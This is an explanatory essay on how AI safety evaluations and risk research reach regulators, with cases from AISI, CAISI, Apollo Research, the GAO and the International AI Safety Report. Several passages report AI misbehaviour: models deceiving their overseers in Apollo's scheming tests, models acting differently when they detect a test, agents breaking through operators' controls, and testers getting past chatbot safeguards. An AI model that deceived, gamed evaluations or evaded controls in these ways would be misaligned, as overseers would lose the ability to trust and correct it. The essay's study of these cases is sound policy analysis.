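# How AI safety research changes regulators' understanding of AI risk

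## What it means for research to change a regulator's understanding

AI safety research is the study of what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they might cause harm. Some of it consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. The rest, risk research, includes experiments, forecasts, incident analyses and evidence reviews. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models), do much of this work. Academics, non-profit groups and government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also do some of it.

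The audience for this research includes regulators, which here means ministries, legislators, financial supervisors and anyone else who makes, applies or supervises rules. AISI and CAISI advise regulators but usually cannot issue rules. Governments have asked for this research, and those that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started a recurring scientific review of the subject. The second edition of that review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected.

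The three competing views of what research does for officials in that position are that it mainly changes how they define the problem, that it supplies the content of their rules, and that politics and incidents determine the decision, with research brought in afterwards. Choosing between these views in a real case, such as the response to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, requires some idea of what a test result means and what would count as a change of mind.

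### What an evaluation measures

Suppose a testing institute builds a copy of a small company's computer network. The software on it has flaws that the vendors announced and fixed months ago, but nobody has installed the fixes. The testers tell a new model to break in and copy a certain file, and they let it try 100 times. It succeeds 40 times, compared with 5 for the same developer's previous model.

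That is a capability score, and it holds for this network, these tools and this time limit. Bengio and colleagues explain that a score is too high if the model was trained on the test tasks, and too low if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. Outside groups have reportedly added scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) to some models and got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had measured. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some behave differently when they detect a test.

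A model's ability to do something is also separate from its propensity, or tendency, to do it. The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that success at a task reveals little about when a system will attempt it or whether its deployment conditions would allow the harm. The testers in the example told the model to break in, so its 40 successes don't show whether it would do so unasked.

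### From capability to risk

Suppose the score is exactly right. It is still not a statement about risk, because risk depends on who attacks whom, how often, and what stands in the way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out one way to add the missing parts. They start from a threat scenario, a particular type of attacker going after a particular type of target, and estimate four quantities for it:

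expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An example with invented numbers shows how much the damage can vary while the evaluation result stays the same. Suppose 200 criminal groups each try to break into ten small firms a year without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. That makes 40 successes and $20 million in damage a year. If every group then gets the new model, the success rate might rise to 3%, rather than 40%, because real firms have alarms and staff, and many have installed the fixes. Damage would rise to $30 million. If the easier work also attracted another 200 groups, damage would reach $60 million. If instead the developer's safeguards kept 90% of the original 200 groups from using the model, damage would be only $21 million. If instead half of the vulnerable firms installed the fixes,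 the $30 million would fall to $15 million, which is less than before the model existed.

A regulator reading a risk estimate can easily overlook safeguards. In an earlier exercise of this type, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated an attacker's chance of success assuming the attacker already had access to the model's abilities. They did not estimate the chance of getting that access, which was a separate number. A regulator who took their estimate as the whole risk would have assumed that the safeguards always fail.

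Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine scenarios, using a panel of nine security specialists for one and language models in place of experts for the others. In seven scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about chances of success, and capability tests are least informative about those quantities. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

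In biology, too, there is a gap between how well models do on tests and how much they have been shown to help people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But trials comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet gave mixed results. The earlier, small trials found little or no benefit, while a later one found a substantial benefit on stand-in tasks. Developers had to decide on protections despite this uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability, although it had not established that the model had done so.

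### Three ways of using a finding

The standard account of how officials use research comes from Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of evaluation. In a 1977 paper quoted by Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". She called this the enlightenment function of research. Two years later she listed the conditions under which a study can settle a decision directly, as summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. The decision must be well defined, the people considering it must have the authority to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive before the decision is made, and not offend strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect all these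 conditions to be met very often.

Her 1979 paper distinguished seven models of research use. Later writers use three types, as in *Knowledge in process* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010), a study of Dutch local health policy. The invented hacking result can illustrate all three.

Instrumental use means the research directly settles a particular decision. For example, a financial supervisor is already rewriting its rule on how quickly banks must install security fixes. It reads that the model breaks into systems through old, published flaws, so it cuts the deadline from thirty days to seven.

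Conceptual use of research changes how officials understand a problem without settling a specific decision. For example, officials at an interior ministry have always assumed that the number of serious attackers depends on the number of skilled people, but they drop that assumption after a briefing on the test. No rule changes that year, but when they next review the budget for protecting hospitals, they ask about attackers they would once have dismissed as amateurs.

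Symbolic use does not change the official's understanding. For example, a legislator who has wanted to ban foreign models for years might cite the 40 successes in a speech, or a ministry that would rather do nothing might commission a two-year follow-up study and answer every question by pointing to it.

*Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), by a National Research Council committee of social scientists, concludes that the boundaries between the types blur in practice. Nobody can observe an official's thinking directly, and officials themselves probably cannot separate the ways they use knowledge. The report also partly defends symbolic use, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence, and over time this leaves more room for argument about facts.

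Conceptual use is the type that matters most for understanding, but Weiss warned that ideas which spread in this diffuse way are often oversimplified or simply wrong, and that the result can be "endarkenment". A minister who leaves the briefing believing that AI can hack any company has changed his mind because of research, but is worse informed than before. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) also reports a complaint that conceptual use can become a catchall. If every study with no visible effect is counted as having "shaped thinking", the claim that research works this way can never be disproved.

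### Framing

One form of conceptual change is a change in how a regulator frames a problem. A framing defines what the danger is, who or what causes it, whom it affects, and which part of government should deal with it. The same 40 successes fit at least three framings.

| Framing | Danger | Cause | Victims | Responsible agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Theft of personal data from small firms | Vendors whose products do not update themselves | The firms' customers | Consumer protection authority |
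| Security | Attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids | Criminals and hostile states with access to the model | The general public | National cybersecurity agency |
| Labour | Fewer junior jobs in security testing | Employers who use the model in place of staff | Security workers | Labour ministry |

The remedy is automatic updates in the first row, limits on who may use the model in the second, and retraining in the third. The test gives no reason to prefer one over another. An official can also greatly change his estimate of a danger without changing the framing, for instance by deciding that the security problem is twice as big as he thought.

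An official can believe a report's findings and still set them aside solely because acting on them seems to be another department's job. De Goede and colleagues collected seventeen barriers between research and policy, including the reader's judgement of who is responsible for acting. Others are whether the problem seems important enough, how it affects the interests of the reader's own institution, and whether a solution is available.

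Researchers frame problems too, often through their choice of scope. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. They narrowed the 2026 edition of their review to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They give sensible reasons, including that other bodies deal with the wider questions. Still, a minister who reads only the 2026 edition gets a different list of AI risks from one who reads the 2025 edition.

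### Stages of uptake

Uptake is the extent to which officials receive, understand, believe and act on research. The usual way to describe it is a ladder that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980. Its first five steps, in plain words, are reception, understanding, changed thinking, effort and adoption. (The last two, implementation and impact, concern what happens once a policy exists.)

A dated email or a calendar entry for a briefing is reliable evidence that officials received the research. They show that they understand it when they can restate the result with its conditions, such as "40 times in 100, on a network without fixes, under instruction". Changed thinking may appear as new terms in speeches and strategy papers, or as a problem that moves from one department's list of risks to another's. Evidence of effort includes drafts, consultations and amendments, even those that fail, while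 evidence of adoption is in the text of a rule.

Studies define the middle step differently. De Goede and colleagues describe it as a change in the way people think. Landry and colleagues wanted something they could count, so they asked scholars whether practitioners had cited their work. Citation is different from a change in thinking, since an official can cite a report without learning anything from it, or learn from it without ever citing it.

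Landry and colleagues used their version to survey Canadian social scientists in 1998 and got 1,229 usable answers. The largest loss came at the first step, where 361 of the scholars rarely or never sent their results to the practitioners concerned. Of the rest, 800 believed that practitioners had read and understood the work, 630 reported citations, and 412 reported that someone had applied it. These figures are the scholars' own impressions, so those for the higher steps are probably too high. Users' receptiveness, as judged by the scholars, helped predict progress on every step except the last, while designing projects around users' needs did not predict progress on any step.

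Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, object that ladders like this assume a fixed order and focus too much on instrumental use. The legislator with the ready-made speech, for example, skips the third step. He uses the test to push for a ban, which is effort, the fourth step, but the test never changed his thinking. Adoption may also have no specific date. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, described how small steps in many offices gradually close off options until a course of action is set, which people only later recognise as a decision.

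### The attribution problem

In the example of the supervisor and its seven-day deadline, suppose the test result came out in March and the new rule in June. The test could explain the rule, but so could other events, alone or together. In February the supervisor got a new head who had long wanted faster fixes, in April criminals shut down a chain of clinics, and in May a neighbouring country introduced its own seven-day deadline. It may not even be clear whether the April attack involved AI, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, incident reports rarely allow anyone to say so with confidence.

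Nobody can observe what a regulator would have thought without a particular piece of research. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of the links between health research and policy and found two main approaches to this problem, each with its own bias. Some investigators start from a piece of research and trace its effects forward. They tend to interview the researchers and people close to the project, and can easily overstate its influence. Others start from a policy and work back. They see rival causes better, but often cannot tell which study mattered, or whether the expert who swayed a committee got the idea from a study. Some scholars no longer try to attribute a policy to particular research, and ask only whether research contributed to it.

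Several types of evidence can still narrow the answer down. Timing is most useful for ruling causes out. If a January draft already contains the seven-day deadline, the March test did not produce it. Citations are weaker evidence than they seem. Weiss pointed out in her address that officials who cite evaluations appear rational to their colleagues and the public, which gives them a reason to cite evaluations even when something else persuaded them. Davies and Nutley add that research people have fully absorbed may leave few signs. A specific detail taken from the research is stronger evidence than a citation. If the rule applies the shorter deadline only to the class of flaws that the testers used, it is hard to see where else that restriction came from.

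Officials' own accounts are indispensable for studying conceptual use, which may leave no documents, but people tend to remember events as neater than they were. Newson and colleagues found that most investigators collected their data after the event, and that those who traced research forward did so two to twenty years later. Notes and interviews from the time are much better evidence, but they are rare.

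Comparing governments comes closer to providing the missing control. If ten supervisors received the same test result and only the one with the April attack changed its rule, the attack probably caused the change, or at least the result alone was not enough. Such comparisons are difficult because governments copy each other and differ in many other ways.

An experiment removes most of these doubts. Researchers could choose at random which officials receive the briefing, then ask all of them how large the danger is and which agency should handle it. The clinics, the new head and the neighbouring country would affect both groups alike, so any difference between their answers would come from the briefing or from chance. But the experiment measures only individuals' answers to a questionnaire, perhaps a few weeks later. A ministry also has to deal with a budget and lobbyists, so it may not act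 as its officials' answers suggest.

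## How test results and risk research reach officials

Landry and colleagues found that more research was lost at the first step, reaching officials, than at any later step. AI researchers have an advantage here because several governments have set up bodies to bring findings to officials. Officials also get information from AI companies, independent evaluators, large reviews of the evidence, campaigners who brief legislators, and researchers who take government jobs.

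### Government testing bodies

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Sunak's account in a 2026 Indian Express feature, they told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. AISI's testers try to get dangerous help out of models and tell the developers what they find. One team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. AISI publishes some of its research and shares the rest only with certain agencies and companies, so an intelligence official may see much more of a result than a legislator does.

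AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. It often tests models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

CAISI does similar work inside the US standards agency, NIST. In May 2026 it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they comment regularly through a group called the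 TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so security officials can see raw results long before the public sees anything.

Since then the public has seen less. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the findings, while others thought the closer tie could give the centre more prominence. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports on models had stopped. The centre still publishes on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft,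 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's term for AI and "uplift" is the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI's tests influence official documents. In October 2026, CAISI and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break through their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But CAISI helped write this guidance, so it provides little evidence about whether the tests persuade anyone else.

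The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, both assesses general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act's rules for them. Findings by its own staff are therefore already with the regulator, whereas AISI has to persuade another part of government before its results can lead to a rule.

### One result, from test to official statement

A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows how quickly a result can reach officials. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises organisations on security. The network had stronger defences than the one AISI used in April to test Claude Mythos Preview, and the testers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through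 in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports 23 completed runs, 12 with the newer model and 11 with the older one. When interpreting the result, it matters that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and that a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials.

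On Sunday 29 November AISI's two directors wrote the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). His office published it on Monday, the same day he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Burnham had the Zero Energy findings before he spoke. AISI published the findings on Tuesday, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public.

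Zero Energy measured hacking, but Burnham's public remarks were broader. In the passages quoted by ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he spoke about AI that improves itself and about keeping humans in control. ITPro traces his remarks to other AISI research, on the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. This is evidence of fast progress in hacking, but hacking tests alone can't show that AI systems will build themselves, which would take a further argument about AI research.

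The NCSC stayed closer to what the test had shown. On Tuesday its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he wrote that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they could not maintain. He added that only the urgency of this advice was new. So the test seems to have raised the agency's estimate of the danger without changing its framing or its advice. It probably helped that the NCSC had advised on the design of the harder tests and knew what they could measure.

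Accounts written for the public were less exact. Mathur's article mentions the setup error but describes Zero Energy as a small, weakly defended network with stronger controls added. AISI used "small" and "weakly defended" to describe the April network. A legislator who relied on the article could easily underrate the result.

By Saturday the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, was using similar language. She said in a speech that AI's capabilities must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. ITPro had paraphrased AISI's warning in nearly the same words. Metreweli may have taken the idea from AISI, but she also said that MI6 was "with the labs", so it could have come from developers. Burnham's warning also had another possible cause besides the test. A week earlier, what he called an AI-enabled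 attack had knocked out services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and he might have given much the same warning without any letter.

### The network of institutes

An official who receives test results from several institutes needs to know whether the results are comparable. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which AISI published in February 2026, sets out what they agreed on.

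The members agreed on eight points. Most are ordinary scientific practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, giving enough detail for others to repeat it, and stating uncertainty. One is that evaluators should make their main findings "legible to policymakers" without leaving out the technical detail. Another is that they should describe each test separately, along with what they did to draw out the model's abilities, which would help readers who would otherwise see only an overall verdict.

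The members did not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, such as the one by Murray and colleagues, so an official may get a well-documented score with no agreed way to estimate damage from it. They also did not settle how much to publish, because a full account of a method can help people misuse it.

Governments also had their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI joined the work to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The announcement calls the consensus preliminary.

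In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, and members published papers on the open questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice, which is to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. These questions are close to the conditions Weiss set for research to settle a decision. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute proposed publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material. The Australian Department of Industry published the guidance itself as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Its publication shows that a government that helped write the guidance endorses it, but not that anyone has yet used it to decide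 what to do about a model.

### Developers' reports and private briefings

Developers usually learn what a model can do before anyone else. When they release a model, they tend to publish a report on their own tests, often called a system card. Some of these reports run to more than a hundred pages, but the company chooses which tests to run and which results to include. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice also agreed to send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, so a regulator receives some of this material directly.

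Private briefings are faster, and officials can ask questions. The best-known example is the 2023 Downing Street meeting, which had an unusually clear result, since Sunak announced AISI that November. But what he heard there were general claims about the pace of progress from three people with a large stake in the subject, and his account comes from an interview about three years later.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before making the announcement. CBS News reports that the NSA described the companies' discoveries,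 alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

The agency issued advice before the public knew what the companies had found, which is good evidence that it used their finding. But the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cyber agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. A legislator or bank supervisor without such a briefing had to rely on the agencies' word. Secrecy was probably right, but it meant that few people outside government and the two companies could check the finding.

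### Independent evaluators

METR in California and Apollo Research in London test AI models and are not part of any developer or government. They publish papers that anyone can read, but officials often seem to get the results secondhand.

Apollo's best-known paper, *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, came out in December 2024. The researchers gave models a goal and tested them in situations where deceiving the people in charge would help to achieve it, and several models deceived them. In many of the tests, the instructions pushed the model hard towards its goal. *The Times* covered the subject, and Apollo made a video presenting the main results in under two minutes. By May 2025, a campaigner was using the newspaper article in meetings with British parliamentarians. A parliamentarian who knew of the finding only from an article or a short video would probably have missed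 how strongly the instructions pushed the models.

METR's influence is harder to trace. In March 2025 it introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AISI figures on cyber tasks that ITPro linked to Burnham's warning use the same general idea. Nobody can be sure that AISI took the idea from METR, but if it did, METR's research helped to shape what a prime minister said without anyone mentioning METR. That would be an example of the fully absorbed research that Davies and Nutley described.

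Independent evaluators can also contribute to larger reviews. Bengio and colleagues list Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research among the people who worked on the 2026 edition of their review.

Some outside groups build tests for the government instead of running their own. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. The answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Models often answered even after they had identified a question as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to judge the questions' quality.

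### Reviews of the evidence

Ministers can't read every paper, and single papers are often wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to deal with both problems. After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes quickly, two shorter updates also came out in October and November 2025.

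Governments can comment on drafts of the international AI safety report but cannot veto its content. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Countries nominate members to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The chair tries to get the panel to agree, but has the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member. Bengio and colleagues state that the experts writing it had full discretion over the content.

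The rules also prohibit policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same text, but officials have to work out its policy implications themselves.

Britain has more influence than other countries over how the report is made. AISI hosts the secretariat, which, under the 2024 rules, advises the chair on choosing the writers and making the text suitable for policymakers. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

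Panel members are supposed to promote the findings of the *International AI Safety Report* in their own countries, according to the UK government page that lists them. In February 2025, weeks after the first edition, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the report warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said it "must be avoided at all costs". The research had clearly reached him, since he repeated a specific distinction from it. But his own department housed the report's secretariat, so his speech is weak evidence that the report persuades governments less involved in it.

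Since July 2026 officials have had a second review to choose from, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN set up. The report aims to balance risks and opportunities and has sections on health, education, agriculture and human rights. A government that prefers to see AI mainly as a means of development can now cite an international scientific panel too.

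### Briefings for legislators

Most legislators have few staff and no technical advisers, and campaigners have begun to provide the advice they lack. ControlAI, a British group that wants strict rules for the most powerful AI, has published an unusually detailed account of its work, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

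She found that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system with unacceptable risks. After a briefing, one in three agreed to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, which meant acknowledging a concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems.

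That is a high rate for such a strong statement, and García Martínez is right to count public support as better evidence than polite remarks. But the figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they may already have been more worried than their colleagues. ControlAI had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's views before and after the meetings. Its account also can't show whether supporters still held the view a year later or whether it affected their votes.

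It is also unclear how much the research itself persuaded parliamentarians. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because listeners ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to convince them. She starts instead with the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who signed a 2023 statement about the risk. She also brings opinion polls and press articles, and avoids technical detail that parliamentarians would forget. This approach is sensible for a 45-minute meeting, but a parliamentarian could leave convinced that important people are worried without understanding any of the experiments.

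American legislators can also request tests. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. In covert tests in spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, each in less than 12 hours. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. Hassan used it that day to call for legislation (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*).

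Hassan said the report showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical". The GAO had been more careful. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and noted that a real attack's success would depend on much more than a chatbot's answers. Hassan had asked for the audit, so she was presumably already worried. Her use of it may have been mainly symbolic, but it also gave her specific facts she could not have had before.

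### Researchers in government jobs

Researchers who join a government bring knowledge that never appears in reports, such as which tests are fragile and which company claims to doubt. AISI's technical staff include former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister. Someone in both jobs can quickly explain a result and its caveats to the head of government.

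The same people can carry ideas abroad. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher, told The Indian Express that AISI had become a template for others. The timing is consistent with the visit having influenced Australia's decision, but Shen helped to organise it and so is not a neutral judge of its effect.

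This advice is mostly private, so outsiders usually see only the advisers' job titles and have to guess at their influence. Former company staff may also bring their old employers' assumptions. Agencies can also lose expertise quickly when people leave. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News.

### How the routes compare

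| Route | Speed | Independence from developers | Detail that reaches officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing bodies | Days to weeks, sometimes before release | Public employees, but developers supply the models | High for security agencies, lower for legislators |
| Developers | Immediate | None | High in private briefings, but the company selects it |
| Independent evaluators | Weeks to months | Separate organisations, though some tests need developers' help | High in the papers, low in press accounts |
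| Evidence reviews | About a year, with shorter updates | Many authors from different institutions | Broad, with little on any single test |
| Campaigners' briefings | Months after the research | Independent, but with a policy to promote | Low |
| Researchers in government | Immediate once they are in post | Varies, since some come from developers | Very high, but rarely written down |

Officials get the fastest and most detailed information from developers or from people who work closely with them. A minister who wants an answer this week will probably have to depend on these sources, while one who can wait a year can get a wider range of scientific opinion. AISI comes closest to offering both speed and some independence, which may be why other governments have copied it.

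Officials often hear the same idea from several sources. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The idea had already appeared in the 2025 international review, Kyle's Munich speech and ControlAI's briefings, and frontier models had recently broken into real organisations during tests. Any of these could be the reason the amendments cover loss of control.

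## The view that research changes how officials define the problem

Officials make far more decisions about AI than researchers could study individually. In one year a technology ministry might set a research budget, hire testers, prepare for a summit and comment on another department's bill. A study aimed at any one of these decisions would probably arrive late or answer a slightly different question. But an official who has learned the concept of a "dangerous capability", meaning something a model can do that could cause severe harm, can use it in all of them. She can ask which capabilities the budget covers, what the testers should look for, and whether the bill would apply before such a capability appears or only after.

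The best argument that research affects officials mainly through conceptual use is that few decisions meet the conditions Carol Weiss set for direct use, whereas officials can remember a concept and apply it when a relevant decision comes up.

The history of "loss of control" fits the argument quite well. The British government used it as one of three headings for risks in an October 2023 discussion paper, and three years later planned to cover it in a cybersecurity bill. Weiss called this kind of slow spread of ideas "knowledge creep" and thought it might take five or ten years, or more.

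Officials can use concepts from research to describe decisions they would have made anyway. The view is therefore right only if research changed which problems officials worked on, who worked on them, or which options they considered.

### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts' concepts enter government in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists.

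The researchers who worried about frontier models in 2023 wanted to prevent catastrophes and believed that larger training runs could produce abilities nobody had predicted. Many of them also wanted governments to have models tested before release. They agreed least on standards of evidence, because nobody had yet settled how to test a model for safety.

Haas expected such communities to matter most when officials are uncertain. He meant that, besides lacking data, officials may not understand how a process works or where it leads, and so may not know what their own country's interests are. Even then, they often seek new advice only after a crisis or shock. Experts can cause the shock themselves if their findings make the news, and the 2023 statement on extinction risk may have worked this way. For their influence to last, the experts also need a place in the bureaucracy, which AI researchers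 got in Britain when the government founded AISI.

Agreement among experts also matters. Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. This is a problem for AI, where researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but they may not need to agree on everything. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studied the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control, and found that they were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Similarly, researchers who disagree about extinction can agree that governments should test models.

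Another explanation of why leaders listen to experts is that they accept only the advice that helps them do what they already wanted to do. Haas considered this, but argued that a leader facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which policy would serve even his own political interests, and may then depend on experts. That seems plausible for a prime minister hearing about frontier models in early 2023, but less so for one who has had three years of briefings.

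Articles in Haas's journal issue found that experts had framed the early debate on the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control, and so had influenced the later negotiations. The article on economic planning after the Second World War found that experts' agreement counted only in areas that politicians were not fighting over. Haas also acknowledged that earlier studies of American policy had mostly found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived. Cross (2013) pointed out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research examined groups of scientists in single cases. Scholars who study one case at a time probably tend to choose cases in which experts seem to have mattered, so this literature is better at explaining how experts succeed than at estimating how often they do.

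### How Britain defined AI risk in 2023

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of governments agreeing to a framing that began with researchers. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that new "frontier AI models" could severely endanger public safety and gave three reasons for regulating them: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and be hard to detect, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly. It recommended risk assessments based on evaluations and concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Its authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among them Jade Leung, later of AISI.

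Meanwhile, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) was consulting more than 50 experts for its own paper. On 25 October, a week before the summit, the government published its main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. *Frontier AI* defined its subject as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. GO-Science used the same wording and called it "the government's chosen definition", which suggests that the government, rather than the scientists, set the scope of their work.

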